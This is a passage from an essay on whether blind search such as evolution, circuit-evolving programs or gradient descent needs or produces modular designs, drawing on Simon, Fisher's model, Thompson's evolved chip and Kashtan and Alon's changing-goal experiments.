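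Simon got his printed figure of about 4,000 by multiplying three ratios. Tempus completes one assembly per watch where Hora completes 111, needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, and loses about 100 parts at each interruption where Hora loses about five. Five is reasonable for Hora's interrupted attempts, but nine out of ten of his attempts succeed, and each of those uses all ten parts. His average attempt therefore takes about 9.6 steps, which roughly halves Simon's ratio. This error doesn't weaken the argument. Simon told his readers not to take the number seriously, and he thought his assumptions understated Hora's advantage, since large unfinished assemblies are probably harder to hold together than the model assumes.

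The chance of an interruption matters much more than this factor of two. If the phone rings with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, Tempus finishes a watch in about 1,720 steps and Hora in about 1,120. Hora's advantage shrinks from 2,000 to one to about 1.5 to one, so subassemblies are practically indispensable only when interruptions are frequent.

Simon applied the story to molecules that meet by chance in a small volume. A molecule drifting away before the next one arrives is the equivalent of a phone call. He concluded that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms.

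### Keeping what already works

Evolution seldom has to start again after a failure. When a mutation kills a bacterium, its neighbours still carry the old genotype, and the next mutation starts from there. Gradient descent also starts each step from the current network. A watchmaker who worked like this would lose only the part in his hand when the phone rang. He would assemble a 1,000-part watch in about 1,010 steps, slightly faster than Hora, who spends extra steps joining his subassemblies and sometimes has to rebuild one.

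Simon wrote that a system that can copy itself can multiply indefinitely after arising a single time. His watchmakers are therefore a better model of how the first self-copying molecules came together than of how their descendants evolved.

The improved watchmaker relies on the generous assumption that a watch with 537 parts holds together. The equivalent assumption for an organism is stronger, because each intermediate has to survive and compete with its relatives. If an improvement takes several changes that are useless or harmful individually, selection won't preserve the first of them while the others arrive, so evolution loses its partial progress much as Tempus did.

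To reach a complex design, a blind search needs a series of stable intermediates, which need not contain stable parts. An intermediate is the whole organism or device at an earlier stage, whereas a part is a piece of it. Simon's terms make the two easy to confuse. He counted nylon, a long chain of identical units that is stable at any length, as a hierarchy in which each level has a span of one. By that standard, a watch that grew one part at a time and held together at every stage would also be a hierarchy, even if every part touched every other and it had no identifiable modules.

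Simon's other example, a safe, shows how much detecting partial success can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly can expect to go through about half of the 10^20 possibilities. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Simon wasn't sure which of his two models was closer to evolution. He thought the watchmaker model gave a very low estimate of what hierarchy saves and the safe might overestimate it.

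A display showing only how many dials are correct, and not which ones, would work almost as well as the clicks, because the burglar could turn one dial at a time and watch the number. But this depends on the dials moving independently. If turning one dial also moved the other nine, a burglar who corrected one would usually spoil others.

### Circuits built from circuits

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested how important intermediates are with a program that invents electronic circuits. In most of their experiments, it starts with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND gates can be combined to compute any logical function. At each step, the program picks two to twelve components, wires them together at random, and compares the result with a list of goals, such as adding two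 numbers or checking whether they are equal. Each goal is a truth table, which gives the correct outputs for every possible set of inputs.

The program keeps a circuit if it has fewer wrong entries than the best one so far for some goal, or if it performs the same function as an existing circuit at a lower cost. It stores the circuit as a component, which later circuits can use like a single gate. Partly successful circuits also become components. One was meant to add two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong. A later circuit combined it with extra wiring that corrected the error, making a working 2-bit adder.

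Within 250,000 steps, various runs produced circuits that add two four-digit binary numbers or check whether they are equal. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur describes long periods when little happened, followed by bursts of invention. A full adder, which adds three single binary digits and outputs a sum and a carry, might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for longer numbers would follow fairly quickly.

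When Arthur and Polak cut the list of goals down to those they thought useful for building adders, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the more general list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder.

Arthur and Polak stress that finding an 8-bit adder by luck is very unlikely, since it is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with 16 inputs and nine outputs. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because random wiring does not sample all functions equally. Nearly all of them would need enormous circuits, whereas the adder can be built from 68 NAND gates. There are roughly 10^205 ways to wire 68 gates to one another and to 16 inputs. Many of these are the same circuit with its gates listed in a different order, and more than one design adds correctly, but a program that tried whole circuits at random would still have no realistic chance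 of finding one that does.

When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list of goals, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, it sometimes found the 2-bit adder before it had finished the full adder. Having the full adder as a goal made the program store circuits that partly achieved it, and those circuits were also useful for building the 2-bit adder.

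The intermediates also have to suit the final goal. When Arthur and Polak set random truth tables as final goals, the program often couldn't reach them from its usual intermediates. Random truth tables also worked less well as intermediates than the usual functions did. Adders suit this kind of search because an engineer or a program can build a large one by repeating smaller ones in a simple pattern.

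Arthur and Polak's experiment doesn't show that search needs modules, because they built the storing of circuits as components, which they call encapsulation, into the program. The search that failed to find a 2-bit adder also had encapsulation, but it lacked a goal that rewarded the intermediate steps. To test the need for modules, an experimenter would have to keep all the goals and make the program alter its best circuits gate by gate, without encapsulation. Adrian Thompson's evolved chip showed in the 1990s that a search can produce some working circuits without a library of components.

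Encapsulation also goes further than modularity. The program knows the exact truth table of every stored circuit, and when it finds a smaller circuit with the same function, it replaces the old one wherever it was used. In Flint's terms, each component comes with a perfectly accurate account of what it does, though a person would not always find that account simple. The experimenters had in effect added a form of factorisation to a random search. Its success is evidence that factorisation is useful to search, but not evidence about whether an ordinary search would come up with it.

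### Information from each attempt

Brian Potter (2026) argues in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* that evolution uses a "very similar trick" to the circuit program. He relies on an idea from his earlier Construction Physics essays on technology. *Information and Technological Evolution* describes finding a new technology as acquiring information efficiently, and *Technology as a Search Problem* adds that each bit of information halves the space of possibilities.

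Simon's safe, for example, has 10^20 possible combinations. Halving that number about 66 times leaves one, so a burglar needs about 66 bits of information to open it. With the clicks, he gets them in about 500 tries, or 0.13 bits per try. Without the clicks, almost every try rules out only one combination, and he averages about a billionth of a billionth of a bit per try.

Potter's simulation of evolution has 100 creatures with 200 genes each. Every gene is either good or bad, and a creature's fitness is the number of good ones. About half of each creature's genes start out good. In every generation, each creature has two children, each gene has a 0.2% chance of flipping when a parent passes it on, and the fittest 100 children survive. As good genes accumulate, mutation does more harm on average, because a random flip is more likely to hit a good gene than a bad one. Each child of a parent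 with 150 good genes gets an average of 0.3 new bad genes and 0.1 new good ones. Selection has to make up that loss before fitness can rise.

In the sexual version, creatures pair up at random and each pair has four children, who take genes from both parents. A child can therefore combine improvements that arose in different families, while an asexual line can accumulate only the improvements that arise within it. Potter thinks that sex and other forms of gene sharing exploit modularity at the genetic level and increase the rate at which a population acquires information.

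The argument is sound for the creatures he simulated, but he acknowledges that he simplified them by making each gene contribute to fitness separately, like the dials of the clicking safe. A gene is equally useful in any body, so mixing two parents' genes can't break up a combination that only works together. The simulation therefore illustrates how sex can exploit modules that already exist. The asexual creatures also improve, which suggests that even in this favourable setting the benefit of mixing genes is speed.

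### Mutations with side effects

Search is harder when one change disturbs many things. *Engineering and evolvability* (Calcott 2014) compares evolution with software maintenance in this respect. Programmers mostly modify existing programs, often without knowing what later versions will have to do. A careful programmer wants software that works now and is easy to change without breaking what works. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart looked for properties that make organisms similarly easy to change. Such properties would make mutations less often lethal and more varied in their effects, and would reduce the number of mutations needed for a useful change.

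Modules may help a blind search because they limit side effects. We can calculate how much they help with a model that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It represents an organism with n numerical traits as a point in n-dimensional space, at a distance z from the best possible combination of traits. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, so it changes nearly all the traits at once. This is called universal pleiotropy, and it means the organism has no modules.

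The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. Let u measure how well the direction is aimed, from 1 for a move straight towards the optimum to −1 for a move directly away. By the cosine rule, the new squared distance is

z² − 2zru + r²

This is smaller than z² when u is greater than r/2z. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the one the organism needs, so u is usually close to 0. Its values follow roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that the mutation helps is therefore about

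1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve falls below x.

With 100 traits and a mutation a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.2z), the expression inside the brackets is 1, and the chance is about 0.16. For a mutation of the same size, the chance is about 0.38 with ten traits and 0.02 with 400. The chance rises as mutations get smaller. With 100 traits it is 0.46 when r is 0.02z, and it approaches one half as r shrinks further, however many traits there are.

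Side effects therefore force the search to take small steps, but they don't stop it. Suppose the search keeps every improvement, discards everything else, and always uses the mutation size that gives the fastest progress. The distance to the optimum, z, then falls by an average of about 0.2z/n per mutation, where n is the number of traits. Halving the distance takes around 340 mutations with 100 traits and around 3,400 with 1,000. Biologists call this kind of slowdown the cost of complexity.

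Going from 100 parts to 1,000 multiplies Tempus's work by about 13,000, while having ten times as many traits in Fisher's model requires only ten times as many mutations. A search can handle that proportional increase given enough time. It may also need fewer mutations than the total number of traits implies, since only a few traits may matter in any one environment, as with the yeast mutants that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

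However, Fisher's model leaves out dead ends, which may be the worst danger for a tangled design. The model has a single optimum with a smooth slope leading up to it, so some small change always helps. Real problems can have points where every small change makes things worse, although a much better solution exists elsewhere. If a machine has 100 switches and its performance depends in an arbitrary way on all their settings together, a search must try all 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, to be sure of finding the best. If the switches instead fall into ten groups of ten that contribute separately to performance, the search can try all 1,024 settings of each group while leaving the others alone, and finish in 10,240 tries.

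This is probably the best argument that search processes need to factorise what they build, and it makes Wolfram's claim look reasonable. But it requires both the problem and the machine to divide into groups. If performance depends on all 100 switches together, giving each group its own circuit board won't help.

### Ten modules in Fisher's model

Fisher's model also allows a direct test of what modules add when there are no dead ends. Suppose that the 100 traits belong to ten modules of ten, and that each mutation changes the traits in only one module. Suppose too that every module is equally far from its best state. Squared distances add up, so each module is at a distance of z/√10 from its own optimum. The chance that a mutation of size r helps is then

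1 − Φ( r√10 / (2z/√10) ) = 1 − Φ(10r / 2z)

This is the same as for 100 traits without modules, because √100 is 10. At r = 0.2z, the chance is still about 0.16. An exact calculation gives 0.17, because the bell curve is a rougher approximation with ten traits. A mutation disturbs a tenth as many traits, but the module it changes is closer to its optimum than the whole organism is, so there is less room for improvement, and the two effects cancel out.

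A search that keeps every improvement is no faster with modules even when only one of them needs to change, for instance when an animal needs different teeth but is otherwise well adapted. A mutation of size 0.2z in the right module helps with probability 0.38, but nine mutations in ten fall in modules that are already at their best, where they can only do harm. Averaged over all mutations, the chance of helping is about 0.04, much lower than without modules. The helpful mutations can be larger, though, so each moves the animal further toward its optimum. At the best mutation size, average progress per mutation is again about 0.2z/100.

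Natural selection doesn't keep every improvement, because a new mutation begins in one individual, which may die in an accident before it breeds. The chance that a beneficial mutation survives this period is roughly proportional to its advantage, so a few large improvements are worth more than many small ones. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, as is usually assumed, and mutations are the best size for each animal, the animal with modules adapts about ten times as fast as the one without. Modules don't speed up adaptation if all ten are equally far from their best states.

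These calculations support Altenberg's point about matching mutations to selection. A lineage whose teeth can evolve separately from the rest of its body benefits from that separation when its food changes, but not when it needs a larger body overall.

### Side effects that cancel

A trait can change on its own even if the mutations that affect it have wide-ranging side effects. In a hypothetical animal, one mutation might lengthen the front and back legs by a centimetre each, while another lengthens the front legs by a centimetre and shortens the back legs by the same amount. Neither mutation is modular, but an animal with both has front legs two centimetres longer and back legs of the original length. If that is the best shape, selection could favour each mutation in turn, because the first brings the animal closer to it, despite the unwanted growth at the back, and the second completes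 the change.

An animal with separate mutations for front and back legs could make the same change in two one-centimetre steps. But it would have only one kind of mutation that alters the front legs, while the first animal has two. Pleiotropy thus has a benefit as well as a drawback, because mutations in more of the genotype can change each trait.

If every available mutation changes the front and back legs by equal amounts in the same direction, no combination of mutations can lengthen the front pair alone. Evolvability therefore requires mutations that are varied enough for their effects to combine in useful ways. Modules are one source of that variety, but the two leg mutations provide it without modules.

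### Time to evolve

These results are compatible with Flint's claim that search doesn't strictly need to factorise, but they also show why the claim may not matter much in practice, where search time is limited. If a design takes 2,000 times as long to find, an engineer with a fixed computing budget often can't find it. How much modules matter therefore depends on how the time they save grows with complexity. For Tempus and the tangled switches it grows exponentially, so beyond some size search can find only modular designs. In the ten-module example of Fisher's model, modules make search at most ten times faster, and often no faster. Evolution has had billions of years, so it can tolerate a search that is slower by many factors of ten.

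The speed of a search also depends on its task. For example, simulated evolution has reached solutions faster under changing goals than under a fixed one, so a comparison on a single fixed task may underestimate the value of modules.

Simon also concluded that "among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." If some lineages happen to be modular and get further in the time available, most of the complex survivors will be modular, even if search doesn't prefer modules or produce them often. A biologist who looked only at the survivors might well think that evolution had aimed for modules.

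This explains living things only if modular lineages turned up in the first place and stayed modular long enough to benefit. Calcott points out that engineers have learned how the tiny hairs on a gecko's foot make it stick, and can build materials that work the same way, without knowing why geckos evolved such feet. Similarly, an account of how modules make a lineage easier to change doesn't explain how the lineage got them.

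## What does search produce when nothing favours modules?

Modular lineages have to appear before they can benefit from being easy to change, so it matters how often a search that rewards only performance produces modules by accident. Flint argues that it almost never does, based on a count of possible artefacts. His count is probably right, but his conclusion also needs an assumption that often fails in biology.

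### The counting argument

In *Search versus design*, Flint imagines reading through every valid Python program. Nearly all of them would be spaghetti code, and a reader would have to discard a great many before finding one that a typical software company would accept. He thinks neural networks are similar. Of all the possible settings of a network's adjustable numbers, those that divide its work into understandable parts form "a tiny manifold", roughly a thin surface in a huge space, so a search that doesn't favour such settings will almost certainly miss them.

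Even if a network starts on the surface, Flint expects each training step to move it further away. Suppose the network has a million possible connections and is modular because the 900,000 between modules have a strength of exactly zero. Moving at least some of these away from zero would almost certainly improve the score a little, so training would move them, and nothing would push them back.

The argument that search will produce an unwieldy artefact because most artefacts are unwieldy holds only if search reaches all artefacts about equally often. Almost none of the possible arrangements of sodium and chloride ions is a neat cubic lattice, yet salt water leaves cubic crystals when it dries. The claim about training steps needs a similar assumption, since a network would stay close to the surface if most of the changes that improved its score fell within modules.

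Search also ends up among artefacts that work, and these may differ from those that don't. Flint discusses an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that many models will perform almost equally well on a finite set of data, and that at least one of them is likely to be understandable. If Rudin is right, a tidy solution usually exists, but a search that doesn't favour tidiness may hardly ever find it, because equally good untidy solutions could vastly outnumber it.

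### A tone detector with no visible plan

The best-known tangled design produced by search is an electronic circuit. Adrian Thompson evolved it on a chip that software can rewire, and described the work in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a ten-by-ten square of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours.

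The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the waves they had to distinguish last about 100,000 times as long.

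Thompson's genetic algorithm had a population of 50 genotypes, each a string of 1,800 bits that directly configured the 100 cells. His equipment loaded each one onto the real chip and fed it ten half-second tones, five of each pitch in random order. The score depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches, so small improvements raised it. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was on the correct side of a threshold had failed.

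The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then identified which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant, one after another, and checking whether the circuit still worked. He could do this to all but 32 of them. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. In one case the damage was severe, although no other cell used the fixed output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. A modularity score calculated from the wiring diagram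 would not include such dependencies.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range in which the population had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model.

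Thompson found the lack of modules unsurprising because nothing in his genotypes favoured them. He explained that human designers break a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they would otherwise have to consider the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution only needed a measure of whether the circuit worked. Flint gives a very similar account of why designers factorise and search doesn't.

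Later probing made the circuit look slightly less tangled. It falls roughly into three parts, one of which produces brief oscillations that the other two turn into a steady output. The cells with no path to the output lie next to the signals between these parts and seem to adjust the timing of those signals. The probing did not explain how the first part registers the length of a wave.

Thompson's result comes from a single run on a small chip, so it proves that a search that doesn't favour modules can produce a non-modular circuit, but not that it usually will. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon also got non-modular circuits when they evolved simulated ones towards a fixed goal. Thompson noted that his search may have favoured compact designs. Even when the score measures only performance, populations in genetic algorithms like his can drift towards designs that most mutations leave unharmed, and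 a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places for a mutation to do damage. He thought this might be why only 32 cells mattered.

### How parts come to need each other

A tidy design can become tangled without any change in what it does. Arlin Stoltzfus described in 1999 how this might happen in cells and called the process constructive neutral evolution. In 2010 Michael Gray and colleagues compared it to a ratchet because the complexity it adds is hard to remove.

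Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, break the process into steps. Suppose protein A works on its own, and protein B happens to stick to it without affecting what it does. A mutation then makes A unstable, which would normally be harmful, but B holds it in shape. Because the mutation does no harm while B is there, selection doesn't remove it, and it may spread through the population by chance (genetic drift). Once every individual carries it, A needs B to work, though the organism is no better off than before. Selection will then remove any mutation that stops B from binding.

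*The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains that chance could undo the dependency only by reversing the particular mutation that created it, while many other mutations could create further dependencies in A or elsewhere in the genome. If 20 possible mutations add a dependency for each one that removes one, dependencies will accumulate even though nothing favours them.

One of the few cases researchers have tested directly is a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. It has a rotating ring of ten protein subunits. In most complex organisms the ring has two kinds of subunit, nine of one and one of the other, but in fungi it has three. The third kind arose when the gene for a subunit was accidentally duplicated.

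At first the two copies were interchangeable. One lost the surface it needed to bind to a particular neighbour, but the other could still fill that place in the ring. The second copy then lost a different binding surface, which the first had kept. Neither could now do the whole original job, so the fungus needed both. Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed an ancestral version of the pump and tested it in modern yeast. The extra kind of subunit had brought no new function, so Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think the addition could plausibly be a neutral increase in complexity.

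They contrast the pump with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, which has four subunits. Subunits first began to work in pairs, and this step may have been neutral. But when two pairs joined, the subunits could affect how readily the others bound oxygen, which was immediately useful. So a molecule's complexity doesn't by itself show that it arose neutrally. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe most proposed examples as speculative, and they acknowledge that the theory still lacks a mathematical model that could predict how often the ratchet operates.

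Neutral evolution may also create modules. If a gene active in both the liver and the brain is duplicated, one copy may lose its activity in the liver and the other its activity in the brain. The organism then needs both copies, just as the fungus needs both subunits. A mutation in the original gene could disturb both organs, but a mutation in either copy can now disturb only one. The same kind of accident has therefore added a dependency while reducing pleiotropy. The ratchet explains why once-dispensable parts become necessary, but it doesn't imply that the whole becomes less modular.

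### Why simple forms turn up so often

Evolution searches by changing genotypes, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. If a million genotypes produce one phenotype and a single genotype produces another, random mutation will find the first phenotype far more often, even if it is equally likely to reach every genotype.

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue that the phenotypes produced by the most genotypes tend to be simple. They demonstrated this with a model in which square tiles stick together on a grid, much as proteins bind to form larger complexes. The genotype is a string of 384 bits that labels the edges of 16 kinds of tile. Labels bind in fixed pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, except for two that bind to nothing. The program puts down one tile and adds others wherever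 they fit until no more can be added.

A symmetric shape uses the same few bonds repeatedly, so only a few labels need suitable values. The rest of the genotype can contain almost anything, provided it doesn't add unwanted bonds. Each label takes six bits. If one shape requires particular values for five labels and another for ten, the simpler shape leaves 30 more bits free, so roughly 2^30 (about a billion) times as many genotypes produce it.

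Johnston and colleagues then evolved populations of 100 genotypes, giving the highest fitness to any shape made of exactly 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the populations, around 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Since all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, selection can't explain why so many were symmetric.

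The general argument comes from the mathematics of computer programs. A monkey at a typewriter with M keys has a chance of 1/M^1,000 of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times will produce one such string, and the monkey has a chance of 1/M^21 of typing it. For a wide class of systems that turn inputs into outputs, the probability P of getting an output p from a random input obeys

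P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) estimates the length of the shortest description of p, and a and b are constants for the system. As descriptions get longer, the maximum probability falls exponentially. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it means that complicated outputs can't be common, while a simple output may still be rare.

Johnston and colleagues found similar patterns in nature. Known complexes of six proteins are much more symmetric than the full set of possible arrangements. RNA folds by bonding to itself, and a strand 30 letters long can fold into about three million patterns. A database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, and the patterns that are common there also tend to be common among random sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. Selection may have contributed to both results, but it would be a strange coincidence if it so often favoured the structures that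 mutation already made common.

The bias probably varies in strength, and Johnston and colleagues expect it to be weak for traits that many genes influence. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn creatures that grow from a few numerical genes, but cautions that clear evidence will be harder to get from the development of real bodies than from molecules.

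These results undermine the assumption of even sampling, at least for phenotypes, but Flint's Python files are closer to genotypes. For every neat program that prints "01" 500 times, a vast number print the same thing after pointless detours. Simple outputs are common because the programs that produce them can contain so many useless instructions. In a protein complex the phenotype is the physical structure, so a bias towards simple phenotypes makes the structure simpler. In software the nearest equivalent is what the program does, which can be simple even if the code is disorganised. The same could be true of a trained network. The counting argument may therefore be wrong about proteins and still be right about the insides of software and networks.

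### A genome is more like a program than a plan

Thompson's genotypes specified each cell on the chip with its own 18 bits. If evolution found a useful arrangement of five cells in one corner, the right mutations would have had to happen again for each copy elsewhere.

A genome is more like a program for building a body than a list of the body's cells. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, while an adult has around 30 trillion cells, so a list would have one bit for every 5,000 cells. Development therefore has to use the same instructions in many places, and adding one more use can be easy. For example, switching on a single gene can give a fruit fly legs in place of antennae. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* likewise treats an organism's form as the product of inherited generative instructions, and stresses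 that changes in the genome don't translate directly into changes in the body.

Flint's remark about the genome's limited capacity therefore weakens his counting argument as it applies to living things, because it gives a reason why evolution would sample possible bodies very unevenly. Evolution may tend towards divisible bodies even without selection, because random mutation is more likely to find bodies that short instructions can build.

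### Simple and repeated parts without modules

Evolution's bias towards simple, symmetric and repeated structures does not show that it produces modules, because simplicity and modularity are different properties. A network in which every node connects to every other is about as simple and symmetric as a network can be, yet it has no modules. With six nodes, such a network has 15 links, and dividing it into two groups of three gives a modularity score of −0.1, worse than leaving it undivided. A car, by contrast, has clear modules, but its engine, gearbox and brakes are so different that each needs a long description of its own.

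Repeated parts can also be tightly coupled. For example, legs that develop from the same instructions and lengthen together may be separate modules of structure but belong to a single module of variation.

A simple program that reuses the same few operations can have the widespread side effects that make blind search difficult. Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme example. These short programs turn a file into a fixed-length string of bits by applying a few operations many times. They are designed to make every output bit depend on every input bit, so changing one letter of the file changes about half of the output bits.

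Even so, simplicity might make modules easier to evolve. Johnston and colleagues point out that simple phenotypes tend to survive mutation unchanged because many genotypes produce them. A robust protein is less likely to lose its original function when it acquires a patch that binds to another protein, so it makes a better component for larger assemblies. They say only that this may help modules emerge. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, go further and claim that simulated evolution can produce modularity if simple mutations are more likely than complicated ones, because evolution then tends to preserve structures that have already appeared. But they built that preference into the mutations, and preserved structures need not be modules.

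### Good predictions from random wiring

A network can be useful without having modules or having evolved. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, Steven Frank (2025) discusses reservoir computing, a technique that feeds a signal into a randomly connected network without changing the connections. Frank compares it to dropping stones into still water. The wave pattern at any moment contains information about when earlier stones fell, although nobody arranged the water to record it.

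Frank's example has 20 nodes and random connections, with about 60% of the possible ones missing. The network receives a signal made from three overlapping waves and updates its nodes by the rule

x(t + Δt) = (1 − α) x(t) + α tanh( W x(t) + V u(t + Δt) )

Here x is the list of node values, u is the incoming signal, W contains the random strengths of the connections between nodes, and V contains the random strengths of the connections from the signal to the nodes. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how quickly the nodes respond. Because each new state depends on the previous one, traces of old signals persist in the nodes.

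Frank then fitted a formula, called the read-out, that predicts the signal two time units ahead from a weighted sum of the node values. He fitted it on the first 200 time units and tested it on the next 100, where the predictions followed the signal well. The formula used only seven of the 20 nodes because he penalised large weights. Without the penalty, it used all 20 and predicted the signal almost perfectly.

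The information that the formula needs is spread across the random network, and another formula could use the same nodes for a different task. No group of nodes has its own function, and Frank suggests that the details of a circuit's wiring may often reveal little about what the circuit does. This supports Flint's claim that a lack of abstraction layers does not prevent a good result. But the search adjusted only the read-out, which Frank had separated from the rest in advance. Unlike Thompson's circuit, his example shows only that a search can use a tangled network, not that it can produce one.

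Frank thinks that evolution may sometimes have started this way. A new sense and a response to it are each useless without the other. An existing network that happens to carry information about the surroundings would let selection begin with the response alone. He expects later selection to prune such networks most thoroughly in bacteria, whose huge populations reduce the role of chance, and least in animals and plants.

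However, Frank notes that a reservoir with some structure often performs better than a randomly wired one, or does the same work with a smaller network. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but they form modules, which may help it compute. If so, selection for performance alone could make a random network more modular.

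## Do changing goals make evolution build modules?

Genetic algorithms usually produce designs without clear modules, such as Thompson's chip, even though they copy the process that gave mammals separate hearts and livers. In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), John Wentworth explains the difference with an idea from a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon: researchers usually set simulated evolution one unchanging task, while organisms face a series of related tasks as their surroundings change.

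Nature differs from a genetic algorithm in many other ways, so changing goals are only one possible explanation for nature's modules. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) attributes modules to a fitness penalty for connections instead. Biologists have tested the idea of changing goals in simulations and on living bacteria, with mixed results.

### Variation of any kind

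In an early version of the idea, any change in the environment promotes modularity. Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002), in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*, ran simple simulations in which modules arose spontaneously when the environment varied. The separation between modules grew with the logarithm of the rate of variation, so going from one change every 1,000 generations to one every 100 would add as much separation as going from one every 100 to one every ten. They predicted that modular organisms would be found where environments change fast, and suggested that engineers could get modular designs from simulated evolution by varying the fitness criteria, whatever the problem.

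The rule can't hold at every rate of change, because if the goal changes every generation, selection hardly has time to act before its direction changes. Later experiments suggest that the kind of change matters as well as the rate.

### Goals with shared sub-tasks

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. In one, they used a genetic algorithm to evolve the wiring of circuits of NAND gates, the component Arthur and Polak's program also started with, towards a required logical function. With a fixed function, the circuits worked but were highly non-modular. In *Changing Times*, a science writer's post from 2010, Alon explains that such runs usually produce a good solution, but "if you open the box, you see that it's not modular".

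Kashtan and Alon then changed the required function every 20 generations. Each new function combined the same sub-tasks differently, an arrangement they called modularly varying goals. The circuits now evolved a module for each sub-task, and after each change, evolution mostly rewired the connections between modules.

In their other experiment, Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a grid four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns counted as objects on the left half, others as objects on the right. When the goal was always to detect an object on the left *and* one on the right, the evolved networks had no clear modules. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved one module for each half of the grid. A small final part combined the two modules' answers, and only this part had to change when the goal switched.

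### One switch worked by hand

A pair of logical goals shows what survives a switch. Suppose the circuit has four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each 0 or 1. The first goal is

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

and the second is

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Four NAND gates can compute X XOR Y, which we can call p:

a = NAND(X, Y)
b = NAND(X, a)
c = NAND(Y, a)
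p = NAND(b, c)

If X is 1 and Y is 0, for example, a is 1, b is 0, c is 1 and p is 1, which is the correct value of X XOR Y. Four more gates compute q, which is Z XOR W. To finish the circuit for the first goal, a ninth gate computes g = NAND(p, q), and a tenth inverts g by computing NAND(g, g).

The two goals disagree whenever exactly one of p and q is 1. This is true of eight of the 16 possible inputs, so when the goal switches, a perfect circuit suddenly gets half its answers wrong. But evolution can repair it by redirecting four connections, provided that there is a spare gate:

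1. One input of g moves from q to p. Now g is the opposite of p, the circuit's output is simply p, and 12 of the 16 answers are right.
2. Both inputs of the spare gate move to q, which takes two changes. The gate now gives the opposite of q. The score stays at 12, because nothing uses this gate yet.
3. One input of the final gate moves from g to the spare gate. The output is now p OR q, and all 16 answers are right.

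The eight gates that compute p and q don't change, and no step lowers the score. A tangled circuit for the first goal may compute the right final answer without any gate that outputs p or q, in which case it couldn't be repaired this way.

The ten-gate circuit also illustrates how Kashtan and Alon measured modularity. If the nodes are the gates and the four inputs, the circuit has 19 links, and dividing it into the two XOR circuits and the final pair of gates gives a Q of about 0.48. To correct for the modularity that random networks have anyway, they used a normalised score,

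Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

where Qrand is the average score of shuffled networks and Qmax is the highest score possible. With three modules, Qmax is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If shuffled versions of the circuit averaged 0.35, its Qm would be about 0.42, while a circuit no more modular than its shuffled versions would score 0. Circuits that evolved under changing goals scored higher on this measure than those that evolved under a fixed one.

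### Why switching can favour modules

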